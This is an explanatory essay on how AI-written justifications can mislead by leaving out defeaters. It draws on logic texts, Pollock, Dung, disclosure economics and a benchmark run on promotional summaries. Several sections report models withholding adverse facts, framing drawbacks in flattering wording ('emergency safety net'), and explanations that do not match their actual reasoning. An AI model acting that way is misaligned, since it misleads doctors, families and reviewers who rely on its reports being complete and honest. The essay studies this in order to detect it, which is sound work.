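# Detecting omitted defeaters in AI-generated justifications

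## Strong arguments, cogent arguments and the defeaters they leave out

In philosophy, a defeater is a fact or argument that takes away the support some reasons give to a conclusion. An omitted defeater is one that the person or model giving the reasons left out. The problem is old, since an argument can mislead even if every statement in it is true. It has become a practical problem because large language models now write justifications in great numbers. A justification here means the reasons a model gives for an answer, recommendation or decision, whether or not those reasons produced it.

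Suppose a hospital uses a model to help choose medicines. For a patient with an infection, the model recommends an antibiotic and gives three reasons. The laboratory report shows that the drug kills the bacterium, the latest blood test shows healthy kidneys, and nothing on the patient's medication list interacts with the drug. All three reasons are true, but the patient has a severe allergy to the drug, which the model's answer does not mention. Someone who checks the answer line by line will find no mistake, because this is an error of omission. In an error of commission, a writer adds something false or alters something true.

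### Strength

In a valid deductive argument, the premises (the statements offered as reasons) cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Omitting other facts does not weaken such an argument because, as Richard Feldman (2014) points out in *Reason and Argument*, premises that guarantee a conclusion still guarantee it whatever else turns out to be true.

The antibiotic argument is inductive, which means it is meant only to make its conclusion probable. In *A Concise Introduction to Logic*, Patrick Hurley calls an inductive argument strong if its conclusion is more likely than not when the premises are assumed to be true. Arguments above that threshold vary in strength. A strong argument can also have false premises. Hurley's example starts from the false claim that every meteorite found so far contained salt and concludes that the next one probably will too.

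A strong argument can also fail when somebody adds a premise. In an example from a University of Hong Kong logic page, a man buys 9,999 of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery, so he will almost certainly win. If we add that he gave away all but one of them, the argument no longer supports that conclusion, even though it is still true that he bought the tickets.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be in the hospital. Before anyone gives a reason, let the odds that the antibiotic suits this patient be even, 1 to 1. Let each of the three reasons have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it is twice as probable if the drug is suitable as if it is not. If the reasons are independent of one another (strictly, independent among patients whom the drug suits and also among patients whom it does not), their ratios multiply:

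1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The odds are now 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9, or 89%. The allergy is 80 times as probable in a patient for whom the drug is unsuitable, which gives it a ratio of 1/80:

8 × 1/80 = 1/10

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Each of the three reasons is still true and still doubles the odds. The argument as the model wrote it is also as strong as before, because strength is a relation between the stated premises and the conclusion, and the allergy is not a stated premise.

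### Cogency

Textbooks mostly use "cogent" for an inductive argument that is good overall, but they disagree about what that requires. East Carolina University's *Strong and Weak Inductive Arguments* and LibreTexts' *Inductive Strength* both set two conditions, a strong inference and no false premises. By that standard, the antibiotic argument is cogent despite the allergy. The LibreTexts example has the same gap: Sam is a line cook, and line cooks generally have good kitchen skills, so Sam can probably cook. But Sam may be the manager's son, just hired and with no cooking experience.

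The two-condition definition gives an awkward result when it counts an argument as cogent even though evidence already available makes the conclusion improbable. A false conclusion alone is no objection to the definition, because any non-deductive argument can turn out wrong through bad luck.

Hurley rules that case out by requiring the premises to be true in a complete sense, so that they don't overlook a crucial piece of evidence that calls for a different conclusion. His example is an argument about a Caribbean beach: swimming there is usually fun, the water is warm today, the surf is gentle and there are no dangerous currents, so it would be fun to swim now. The argument is cogent if those premises cover everything important, but not if several large dorsal fins are cutting through the water. Hurley calls this the total evidence requirement, which says that a conclusion must be based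 on all the relevant evidence available.

The proviso about missing evidence is easy to overlook. Hurley counts completeness as part of what "true" means, so his summary diagram shows a cogent argument as a strong argument plus all true premises and leaves out the proviso. Ferreira (2023), in *Inductive Reasoning*, lists two tests for cogency in a table and adds the total evidence requirement only in the next subsection. A student who stopped at the table would judge the antibiotic argument cogent, even though it fails that requirement.

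Feldman's "cogent" means roughly what Hurley means by "strong", that the premises, if true, would make the conclusion probable. Feldman uses "strong" for an argument that is also not defeated by anything else a particular person knows. *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency* (Godden and Zenker, 2016) describes a third usage, from informal logic, in which an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Under that definition, an omitted allergy would presumably count as a failure of sufficiency. In what follows, "strong" has its common textbook meaning and "cogent" has Hurley's, which is the one that distinguishes the misleading antibiotic argument from an honest one.

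Hurley's definition makes arguments harder to check. A checker can judge strength from the text alone and can test each premise against its source. But to find out whether the argument meets the total evidence requirement, the checker has to know, or go and look for, something the text does not mention. Dauer (1994), reviewing Feldman's book in *Reason & Argument by Richard Feldman*, wonders whether any significant notion of inductive cogency can exist apart from the total evidence, since the total evidence can always overturn the argument. One answer is that such a notion is useful because it can be checked without searching for omitted evidence, as long as nobody takes a positive result to mean that nothing is missing.

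### The total evidence requirement

The rule goes back at least to Rudolf Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, his 1950 version covers the total relevant evidence available to a scientist, or to her scientific community, at the time. Carnap treated the rule as part of the methodology of induction, not part of inductive logic itself. The logic gives the probability of a hypothesis on any body of evidence, and 89% is the correct probability given the three reasons about the antibiotic. The rule specifies which body of evidence people should use when they decide what to believe or how to act.

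Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, describes the puzzle that Carnap and Carl Hempel used the rule to solve. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and people of that age have some probability *r* of living another fifteen years. He is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and for that group the probability is a lower number, *s*. Both statements about his age are true, yet they seem to give him two different probabilities. Carnap and Hempel answer that neither inference is legitimate, because anyone who knows both statements knows that Jones is between fifty-five and sixty. The hospital case has the same structure. A writer who cites the three reasons gets 89%, while one who starts from even odds and cites only the allergy gets about 1%. All the premises in both arguments are true, but the total evidence gives 9%.

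Suppes himself distrusted the rule, for two reasons. First, people estimate probabilities all the time without listing their evidence. Weather forecasters do this, and anyone who catches a ball does it less consciously. Statisticians sometimes leave out part of their own data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. If Jones were a friend, nobody could write down everything they knew about him. Second, deductive logic has no such rule, and Suppes thought it suspicious that induction should require a wholly new principle.

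He preferred to state a probability together with the evidence it is based on. If the probability of suitability given these reasons is 89%, and the reasons are true, it follows that the probability is 89% relative to those reasons, but not that the original, unconditional probability is 89%. Stated this way, the two figures for Jones no longer contradict each other, since each is relative to different evidence.

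This removes the paradox, but it does not tell a doctor what to prescribe. She needs one number to act on, so she still has to decide which evidence to use. Still, Suppes's diagnosis fits misleading justifications very well. "89% likely to be suitable, given these three reasons" is correct even with the allergy on the chart. The harm comes when the qualifying phrase is left out, as it is in a plain recommendation. Suppes is also right that nobody can list all the evidence. But a writer can consider what is available and report the parts that would change the conclusion, which is all that Hurley's wording requires.

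Feldman ties the requirement to a person. Boris is a student at State U., and most of the students there voted, so Boris probably voted. You happen to know that Boris was out of town on election day and that nobody who was out of town could vote. The premises are still true and the pattern of reasoning is still a good one, but the argument should no longer persuade you. In Feldman's definition, a person's total evidence defeats an argument when three things hold:

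1. the premises would make the conclusion probable (he says "the argument is cogent");
2. it is reasonable for the person to believe the premises;
3. it is also reasonable for the person to believe some further premise which, once added, leaves an argument that no longer makes the conclusion probable.

An argument is strong for a person, in Feldman's sense, if it meets the first two conditions and the person's total evidence does not defeat it. The same argument can therefore be strong for one reader and weak for another. He insists that this is not a matter of opinion, because it depends on what evidence each reader has.

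By this definition, the antibiotic argument is strong for a doctor who has read the model's three reasons and knows nothing else about the patient. On Feldman's account, it is reasonable for her to believe the conclusion. She has made no error in reasoning, so a course in logic would not have protected her. She needed the omitted fact, or some reason to suspect that a fact was missing.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

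John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the word "defeasible" to a 1948 paper by H. L. A. Hart in the philosophy of law. An argument is defeasible if new information can oblige someone to give up its conclusion without giving up any of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* places Pollock's lasting contribution in a line of work that began in 1967. He saw that new information can defeat an argument in two ways.

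A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. A rebutting defeater need not be decisive. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some swans are not white, he could be wrong, but his testimony is still a reason against the conclusion.

An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a reason and the conclusion without giving evidence that the conclusion is false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is not evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. It only means that we can no longer rely on what Herbert says. Pollock (1994) gives a simpler example in *Justification and Defeat*. If an object looks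 red, that is a reason to think it is red, until one learns that red lamps are shining on it. The lamps are not evidence that the object is some other colour. Pollock remarks that everyone in the field recognised rebutting defeaters, but researchers had sometimes overlooked undercutting ones.

In the hospital example, the allergy is a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead that someone mislabelled the sample tube and the bacteria came from another patient. This is an undercutting defeater: the laboratory report still lists the bacterium as one the drug kills, but it now has no bearing on this patient. The report's likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1, so the odds fall from 8:1 to 4:1.

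| What the calculation includes | Odds that the drug is suitable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons at all | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The three reasons | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The three reasons and the mislabelled tube | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The three reasons and the allergy | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| The three reasons, the mislabelled tube and the allergy | 1 to 20 | 5% |

An undercutting defeater can remove only the support that its target reason provided. Even if the whole chart belonged to another patient of the same name, so that all three reasons lost their force, the odds would only return to 1 to 1. A rebutting defeater can lower the odds below that.

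Undercutting and rebutting defeaters also differ in a way that the probabilities can hide. A mild rebutting fact with a ratio of 1/2 would bring the odds to 4 to 1, just as the mislabelled tube does. But if the justification leaves out the laboratory report, the two remaining reasons give odds of 4 to 1, and the mislabelled tube makes no further difference because there is nothing left for it to undercut. The mild rebutting fact still halves the odds, to 2 to 1. So whether a writer has omitted an undercutting defeater depends on which reasons the writer gave, and a checker can look for one by starting from each stated reason. The stated reasons don't show where to look for a rebutting defeater, so to find one the checker has to start from the conclusion and ask what else bears on it.

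Pollock later thought that a defeater too weak to overturn an inference can still reduce the support for its conclusion, and that several defeaters can together overturn an argument that none would overturn alone. Odds can roughly illustrate this, though Pollock has his own algorithm for degrees of justification. Three facts with ratios of 1/2 would together lower the odds from 8 to 1 to even, so the conclusion would no longer be more probable than not. A checker who tested each fact separately would find that none of them overturns the argument.

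A defeater can itself be defeated. Simon's remark about Herbert reinstates the swan argument by removing the objection to it. If a later test had shown that the patient is not allergic and that the old entry was a mistake, the odds for the antibiotic would return to 8 to 1. Read literally, Feldman's definition gives the wrong result in such cases. A doctor who knows about both the entry and the later test has a further premise, the entry, that would spoil the argument if she added it alone. The definition therefore counts the argument as defeated, although her evidence as a whole supports it. The solution is to assess the argument against all her evidence together. Pollock does this by working out the status of each argument from the whole network of arguments for and against. Work on the formal theory of argumentation has since developed models of such networks.

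Sometimes the network leaves two conflicting conclusions tied. Pollock holds that if two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, we should believe neither. In his medical example, the evidence for two diseases is evenly balanced, and treating one of them at random could gravely harm a patient who would have been fine untreated. A justification that cites only one of two equally reliable but conflicting test results makes an unresolved question look settled.

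### Whose evidence counts

"All the available evidence" is ambiguous unless we say who it must be available to. Carnap names the scientist or her community, and Feldman names the individual weighing the argument. Hurley refers to all the known evidence without saying who has to know it. For a justification, the phrase could mean the evidence the writer had, the evidence the reader has, or everything that somebody could have found.

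A withheld defeater is one that the writer had and left out. The allergy is a withheld defeater if it was in the chart the model received and the justification doesn't mention it. The term applies whatever the motive. A model might leave out the allergy because its instructions asked for a short answer, and the doctor would be just as badly informed as if the omission were deliberate.

The allergy might instead be recorded at another hospital, whose records the model could have searched but did not. It is then a missed defeater, one that was available but that the writer never found or recognised. The justification is faultless if judged only by what the writer had, but it fails if judged by what anyone could have found. If the allergy first appears with this very dose, and no record or test would have revealed it, then the defeater was available to nobody, and a justification that omits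 it is unlucky rather than defective.

The definition includes "recognised" because a writer can have a fact and miss its significance. Pollock distinguishes what a reasoner is justified in believing now, which depends partly on how far the reasoning has got, from what would be warranted once all the possible relevant reasoning was complete. If a patient's chart records an allergy to a drug from the same chemical family as the one a model recommends, the model may read the entry and never make the connection. The model has then missed the defeater, but from the outside it looks exactly as if the model had withheld it. The distinction is even less clear for language models because a model may correctly state that the two drugs are related when asked, yet not mention this when recommending one of them. It is hard to say whether such a model had recognised the defeater. The case is much clearer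 when the whole defeater is stated in a document that the model received.

The distinction is blurred but worth keeping, because the two faults call for different checks. A checker can find a withheld defeater by comparing the justification with the material the writer had. That comparison will miss a fact that isn't in the material, and it may miss one whose importance takes further reasoning to see. Finding those takes a new search or fresh thought, and it isn't obvious when to stop. Carnap's phrase "available at the time" excludes discoveries not yet made, but it leaves open whether a fact counts as available if finding it takes a minute, or a month. Presumably that should depend on what is at stake.

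The reader's evidence also affects which facts a justification can safely omit. Carnap describes a juror who judges a defendant on what came out at the trial and on any relevant general knowledge the juror already has. Similarly, a doctor reading a model's justification already knows that allergies to antibiotics can be dangerous, but she cannot know that this patient has one unless someone tells her. It is therefore often safe to leave general facts out of a justification written for an expert, but much less safe to leave out particular facts about the case.

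### When an omission is harmless

Every justification leaves out almost all facts, and most of these omissions do no harm. Some facts are irrelevant, such as the patient's eye colour, which has a likelihood ratio of 1. Background premises can usually be left out too. Pollock notes that it is natural to give "Herbert says so" as one's reason without adding that Herbert is an ornithologist and that ornithologists are reliable about birds. Leaving out a fourth reason in favour of the drug would only make the case for it look weaker than it is.

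Other omitted defeaters are facts the reader already knows. If the doctor entered the allergy in the chart herself, the model's recommendation is still bad, but the omission has not misled her. The same text could mislead a colleague covering the night shift, so whether the omission is harmless depends on who reads the answer.

A defeater may also have been defeated. If the later test showed that the allergy entry was wrong, the writer can leave out both the entry and the test, and the odds stay at 8 to 1. A brief mention of both may still be worthwhile if the reader is likely to find the old entry without the test.

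Other facts count only slightly against the conclusion. A fact with a ratio of 9/10 would lower the odds from 8:1 to 7.2:1, or the probability from 89% to 88%. An argument would have to omit twenty independent facts of that size before the odds for the antibiotic fell below even. How large a drop matters depends on the decision. A fall from 89% to 80% may make no difference when choosing a mild drug for a minor infection, but it may matter a good deal when the wrong drug could kill.

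So the test for a faulty omission is whether the missing fact, taken together with everything else available, would oblige this reader to reach a different conclusion. A checker that flagged every absent fact would flag the eye colour as well as the allergy, and would penalise a short, sound answer for being short.

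## Theory: what a reader can infer from silence

A checker who wants to apply that test rarely has all the available evidence. She has the justification and perhaps the documents the writer worked from, and she can see that the text does not mention an allergy. Argumentation theory explains why she cannot tell from the text alone whether its conclusion stands. A recent proof about reviewing lists shows what even a perfect reviewer cannot certify, and the economics of disclosure shows when silence is evidence.

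### Arguments outside the text

Pollock judged each argument by its place in a whole network of arguments for and against. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced such networks to a very simple form. His argumentation framework is a set of arguments plus a record of which arguments attack which. It ignores what the arguments are about and how they work internally. He wanted to capture an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and needed only a few definitions:

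- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and every member is acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.
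- The grounded extension is what a cautious reasoner accepts. In a finite framework, one starts with the empty set, collects every argument acceptable with respect to it, then collects every argument acceptable with respect to the result, and stops when nothing changes.

In the hospital example, let *d* be the model's argument for giving the antibiotic, *a* the argument that the patient is allergic and should not have it, and *t* the argument that a later test showed the allergy entry was wrong.

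| Arguments | Attacks | First round | Second round | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | none | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| *d*, *a* | *a* attacks *d* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *d*, *a*, *t* | *a* attacks *d*, *t* attacks *a* | *t* | *t*, *d* | *t*, *d* |

When *d* stands alone, nothing attacks it, so it is accepted in the first round. Adding the allergy, *a*, gives *d* an attacker that is itself unattacked, so only *a* is accepted. When the later test, *t*, is added as well, *t* is accepted in the first round because it has no attackers, and *d* is accepted in the second because *t* attacks *a*, the only argument against *d*. In each row the accepted set is also the only preferred extension.

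The wording of *d* is the same in all three rows, so a checker who has only the model's text must assess it as in the first row, whatever the patient's chart contains. If it turned out that the laboratory had mixed up the samples for the later test, *d* would be defeated again. Whether *d* stands depends on the arguments that attack it, those that attack its attackers, and so on. Irrelevant facts such as the patient's eye colour don't affect the result, but a single unseen argument further up the chain can reverse it.

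Someone still has to decide which arguments attack which. The allergy and the recommendation have contradictory conclusions, so one could let *a* and *d* attack each other. In Dung's example of this structure, Richard Nixon was probably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and probably not one because he was a Republican. There are two preferred extensions, one for each view, and the grounded extension is empty. That result is sensible for two equally reliable tests that disagree, but it is too favorable to the antibiotic, because on the odds worked out earlier the allergy easily outweighs the three reasons for the drug. The table therefore gives the allergy a one-way attack, which is justified by the odds and not by the framework.

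The framework also has trouble with small defeaters that overturn an argument only in combination, because none of them alone would justify drawing an attack on *d*. Someone would first have to notice that they belong together and combine them into one argument. Dung's theory computes what follows from a set of arguments, but a checker's main difficulty is that she may not have the full set.

### What a reviewer cannot certify

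In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study language models that write answer keys and software tests. A key that should list every acceptable answer can include a wrong answer or omit a right one. The researchers prove that reviewing a key for one error is very different from reviewing it for the other, even for a reviewer with powers no real reviewer has.

Suppose the reviewer can name any candidate answer and learn without error whether it belongs in the key. The proof limits this reviewer in two ways. The reviewer must ask about fewer candidates than there are outside the key, and has no certificate of how many answers the complete key should contain or what they should cover.

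Under these rules, the reviewer can easily find wrong entries by asking about each entry in turn, so a key with ten entries takes ten questions. Missing entries are harder to rule out. Suppose that 500 candidates lie outside the key, and the reviewer asks about 499 of them and learns that none belongs. These answers would be the same whether the key is complete or the 500th candidate belongs in it, so the reviewer cannot certify that nothing is missing. To settle the matter, the reviewer would have to name the remaining candidate, but thinking of candidates is the task at which the key's author may have failed.

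Chen and colleagues do not discuss justifications, but the proof does not depend on answer keys. One can treat a justification as containing a list of the facts that count against its conclusion. In the antibiotic case that list is empty, and the candidates for it are all the facts that might rule out the drug. A checker who confirms the kidney result and the medication list has checked only what the model wrote.

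A review that only deletes errors therefore leaves omissions in place. Each round can raise the share of the key's entries that are correct, but not the share of all correct answers that the key contains. If a colleague strikes a doubtful reason from the antibiotic recommendation, the text becomes more accurate, but it still doesn't mention the allergy.

The result means that a reviewer cannot certify that nothing was omitted, though she may still notice an omission. Any doctor who thinks to ask about allergies will find this omission. In their experiments with planted errors, described later, model reviewers did propose missing entries. The proof covers the worst case, in which the missing item is the one that nobody named, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

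It also does not apply when the reviewer has time to ask about everything. If the patient's chart has 200 entries, she can read them all and in principle find any withheld defeater that a single entry states outright. This is harder when a defeater consists of two entries that are harmless separately, since 200 entries make 19,900 pairs. If the writer missed a defeater because it was in records they never opened, the reviewer may have no list to go through.

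A certificate can help a checker detect an omission even when nobody knows what is missing. Chen and colleagues distinguish a certificate of number from one of coverage. An example of the first is a chart whose front page lists the number of safety alerts as three. If the model's answer deals with only two, the checker knows that one is missing but not which. An example of the second is a hospital rule that every recommendation must include a line on allergies. If an answer lacks that line, the checker can see that it is incomplete. In both cases, she still has to find the missing fact before she can repair the text.

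A required line also prevents the model from omitting the allergy without writing something false, such as "no known allergies", which a checker can catch by comparing that line with the chart. However, a list of required lines covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that certificates are unavailable precisely when the complete set is unknown and someone is trying to write it down. This is less of a problem in prescribing than in many fields, because experience has already revealed most of the dangers.

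A fixed list also gives a partial check some value. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a fault, however the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule that must meet *J* requirements. If the organiser picks one at random and checks it correctly, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/*J*. Similarly, a checker who reads 50 of the chart's 200 entries at random has a 25% chance of finding the one that records the allergy. She may do better by questioning the model about whatever occurs to her, but she cannot calculate her chance of success.

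### Why a sceptical reader can force disclosure

Economists have studied silence by asking what an interested party would have reported if the news had been good. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal them or report them as vaguely as he likes, but he cannot report anything false. The buyer then decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity.

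Suppose products come in five grades of quality, from 1 to 5, all equally common, and every seller knows his own grade. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would expect a grade of 3. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 would do better by proving their grade, so they disclose. The remaining silent sellers now average 2, so sellers of grade 3 have a reason to disclose. That leaves grades 1 and 2 with an average of 1.5, so sellers of grade 2 disclose too. Only sellers of grade 1 are still silent, so buyers know that a silent seller has the lowest grade. Economists call this process unravelling.

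The general proof starts from the fact that a salesman can always report everything. In equilibrium, he therefore never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full facts support. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy also makes estimates that are right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can never be too high, so the buyer ends up as well informed as if he had seen everything. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

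The buyer in this equilibrium is extremely sceptical, which is why the salesman discloses. If the salesman reports only that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it does not exceed it by much. A doctor with the same attitude would take "kidney function is acceptable" to mean barely acceptable, and would treat silence about allergies as a sign that the patient has one. To get her to accept a sound recommendation, a writer would have to show her that the allergy record was clear.

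Milgrom's argument explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", so he can detect concealment. The reviewer of the answer key had no such verifiable statement. If a hospital form has a box for allergies, a sceptical doctor can notice that it is blank and insist on an entry, but she cannot tell from a free-form answer whether the writer has anything more to report.

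Full disclosure can also fail because answers are short. In a variant of the model, the buyer can take in only *k* of the available pieces of data, which are drawn independently from the same distribution. Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item he has seen. If a model had twenty facts of that kind and reported the best three, each of which doubled the odds, the doctor could infer that none of the other seventeen more than doubled them, but one of those could still have a ratio of 1/80.

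### When the writer may not know

A seller may be silent because he has no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager has no information with some probability, and investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

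This stops the unravelling partway. Take 100 sellers, and suppose that 50 do not know their grade and cannot prove their ignorance, while the other 50 are spread evenly over the five grades. If the informed sellers of grades 1 and 2 stay silent, the silent group has 70 members and their average grade is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 2.57

A seller of grade 3 still gains by disclosing, but a seller of grade 2 now does better by staying silent, like the sellers who don't know their grade, so the process stops there. Of the 70 silent sellers, 20 are concealing bad news, and even a perfectly rational buyer cannot tell them from the 50 who don't know.

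An AI writing a justification often has no defeater to report, either because none exists or because it did not look hard enough to find one. How much its silence reassures a reader depends on how often defeaters exist, how often the AI finds them, and how often it reports those it finds.

Suppose 20% of recommendations have a defeater, and the writer finds 90% of these defeaters and never reports a false one. One kind of writer always reports the defeaters it finds, and another never does. The table below gives figures for 1,000 recommendations. Its last column is for a reader who thinks both kinds of writer are equally likely.

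| | Always reports | Never reports | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with a defeater | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Defeaters the writer finds | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Defeaters the writer reports | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Recommendations silent about defeaters | 820 | 1,000 | 910 |
| Silent recommendations that have one | 20 | 200 | 110 |
| Chance of a defeater, given silence | 2.4% | 20% | 12% |

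When the writer always reports, silence cuts the risk from 20% to 2.4%. When it never reports, silence is worthless as evidence and the risk stays at 20%. For other values, let *p* be the share of recommendations with a defeater, *f* the share of defeaters the writer finds, and *r* the share of those it reports. The chance of a defeater given silence is then

*p*(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *pfr*)

The risk of an omitted defeater depends on the finding rate *f* and the reporting rate *r* only through their product, so a reader cannot tell from silence whether a writer is careless or evasive. A writer who finds only half the defeaters but reports all of those leaves a risk of 11%, almost the same as in the mixed case.

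The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. In the mixed case, 110 silent recommendations have a defeater. The writer withheld it in 90 of them and missed it in 20. If a checker compared every justification with the material the writer had and caught all 90, 820 recommendations would still be silent, and 20 of those (2.4%) would have a defeater. Silence from an unknown writer would then be as reliable as silence from one who always reports. Getting below 2.4% would take a new search for defeaters the writer missed.

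A reader who sees many recommendations from the same writer can learn whether that writer always reports defeaters or never does. A writer who always reports them would mention none in ten straight recommendations only about 14% of the time, so seeing ten without one raises the odds that the writer never reports from even to about 7 to 1. The risk in each of those ten recommendations is then about 18%, rather than 12%. A single reported defeater would show that the writer always reports, if writers really came in only these two kinds.

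*Strategic Argumentation* analyses a population of financial advisers in which some are honest and others earn a commission on one fund. The advisers cannot lie, but they can choose which arguments to report. The calculation above is cruder because it fixes how often each kind of writer reports a defeater. An adviser with an agenda might admit a minor drawback to look honest, and one reported defeater would then be much weaker evidence of honesty.

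### Competing writers

A reader who cannot trust one interested party to be complete can listen to two with opposite interests. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, qualify the conventional view that such competition brings out all the relevant information. A decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because her scepticism can force disclosure. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

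Gentzkow and Kamenica's underlying condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Suppose one model argues for the antibiotic and another argues against it. Disclosing an allergy helps the case against the antibiotic, while disclosing that the chart lists no allergies helps the case for it. The doctor needn't know in advance that allergies matter, because one side's argument will include that information.

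Competition does not always have this structure. Two sales representatives might promote rival antibiotics from the same chemical family, to which the patient is allergic. However fiercely they compete on price and side effects, neither has a reason to mention the allergy, because it would rule out both products. The same could happen if a hospital asked two models to argue for different drugs without asking either model to argue against both.

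The condition also concerns what the parties want, and it assumes they know the facts. An opponent who has never seen the other hospital's records cannot report the allergy, even if it would help their case. Competition therefore works best against withheld defeaters. It helps with missed ones only if the opposing side searches in different places or recognises different things, which two copies of one model may not do. The debate experiments covered later test how much an opponent helps in practice.

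### Assumptions that are doubtful for language models

These games assume that the salesman cannot lie, so the buyer can take each of his statements as true. A reader cannot do the same with a language model's report, because the model can state falsehoods. She can come close to the buyer's position by checking each statement against its source, but a claim such as "I found no other concerns" has no source to check.

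It is also doubtful that a model knows what it would have to disclose. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's explanation of its own answer may not reflect the process that produced it, and that its written reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer. A person who claims to have reported everything presumably knows whether that is true, even if they are lying, but a model could make the same claim with no reliable way of knowing. Asking a model "Is that everything?" is therefore at best a weak substitute for a certificate.

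Unravelling also requires the writer to anticipate the reader's suspicion and respond to it. A salesman discloses because he expects silence to lose him a sale. A model may omit an allergy because the prompt asked for three sentences, or because its training favoured confident answers, and a doctor's private scepticism will not change that. Her scepticism could have an immediate effect if she put her question into the prompt, or a slower one if readers penalised silence and developers therefore trained models to disclose. The silence calculation requires only that the writer find and report defeaters at stable rates, so it applies even if the writer has no motives.

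The rates at which a model reports defeaters may not be stable either. The same model might reliably mention allergies but rarely mention that a study was small, or it might report fewer defeaters when a user already sounds convinced. A doctor who assumed that each model either reports defeaters or doesn't would then be wrong to extend her trust in its silence about allergies to its silence about the quality of the evidence.

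The theory also idealises the reader. Little (2023) surveys formal models of persuasion but considers only readers who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a reader assumes that a model always reports but it never does, the reader will estimate the risk at 2.4% when it is 20%. A later section covers laboratory tests of how people interpret silence.

Even an ideal reader would need figures for the formula, and the 20% and 90% used here are invented. Nobody can estimate the real figures just by reading justifications, because a justification that mentions no defeater looks the same whether or not the writer found one. Estimating them requires cases in which the defeater is known beforehand, so that someone can count how often models mention it.

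## Experiments on what models leave out of their justifications

Few tests of language models measure what the models leave out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure whether models mislead people, deliberately or not. All 50 test whether models make things up. Only nine (18%) test whether models leave out relevant information, and three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Shi and colleagues note that omissions are hard to score because someone first has to specify what the text should have contained.

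One solution is to control the information and tools a model has. Researchers have given models a few adverse facts, blocked their access to a document or broken a tool, and then checked whether the models mentioned these facts or problems in what they wrote.

### Adverse facts in plain view

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether a model leaves out drawbacks when it has something to promote. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision and lists six short facts, three in favour of the option on offer and three against it. In one, a family is considering a health insurance plan. The facts include that the plan charges a fixed fee for primary care visits but covers no care outside its network except in listed emergencies.

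Every model wrote two short summaries to help the family decide, one under neutral instructions and one in the role of an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join. The facts and their order stayed the same, and neither set of instructions suggested leaving anything out. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and rewrote some. The 12 model set-ups included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, some with a reasoning mode switched on.

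The goal made omissions more common, but they stayed rare:

| | Neutral instructions | Promotional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse facts left out, of 5,760 | 23 | 85 |
| Favourable facts left out, of 5,760 | 40 | 66 |
| Summaries containing all six facts, of 1,920 | 1,858 | 1,783 |

The share of adverse facts included in the summaries fell from 99.6% to 98.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, accounts for 20 of the 85 omissions, while GPT-5.4 left out two adverse facts under either set of instructions. Even these counts may be too high, because they rely on another model to match sentences to facts. When the researchers audited 600 of that model's decisions, they found that it had missed 11 of the 65 facts present in the text and wrongly reported two others.

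The goal had a larger effect on how models presented the facts. One promotional summary described the restriction on out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net" and called the family's maximum yearly cost "just $8,900". A model judge scored each sentence 1 if its wording favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against the goal and 0 if it was neutral. The promotional goal raised the average score by 0.20. Favourable facts also came before adverse ones in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, with ties counted as half. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. A checker who only checked that the six facts were included would find nothing wrong with the promotional summary.

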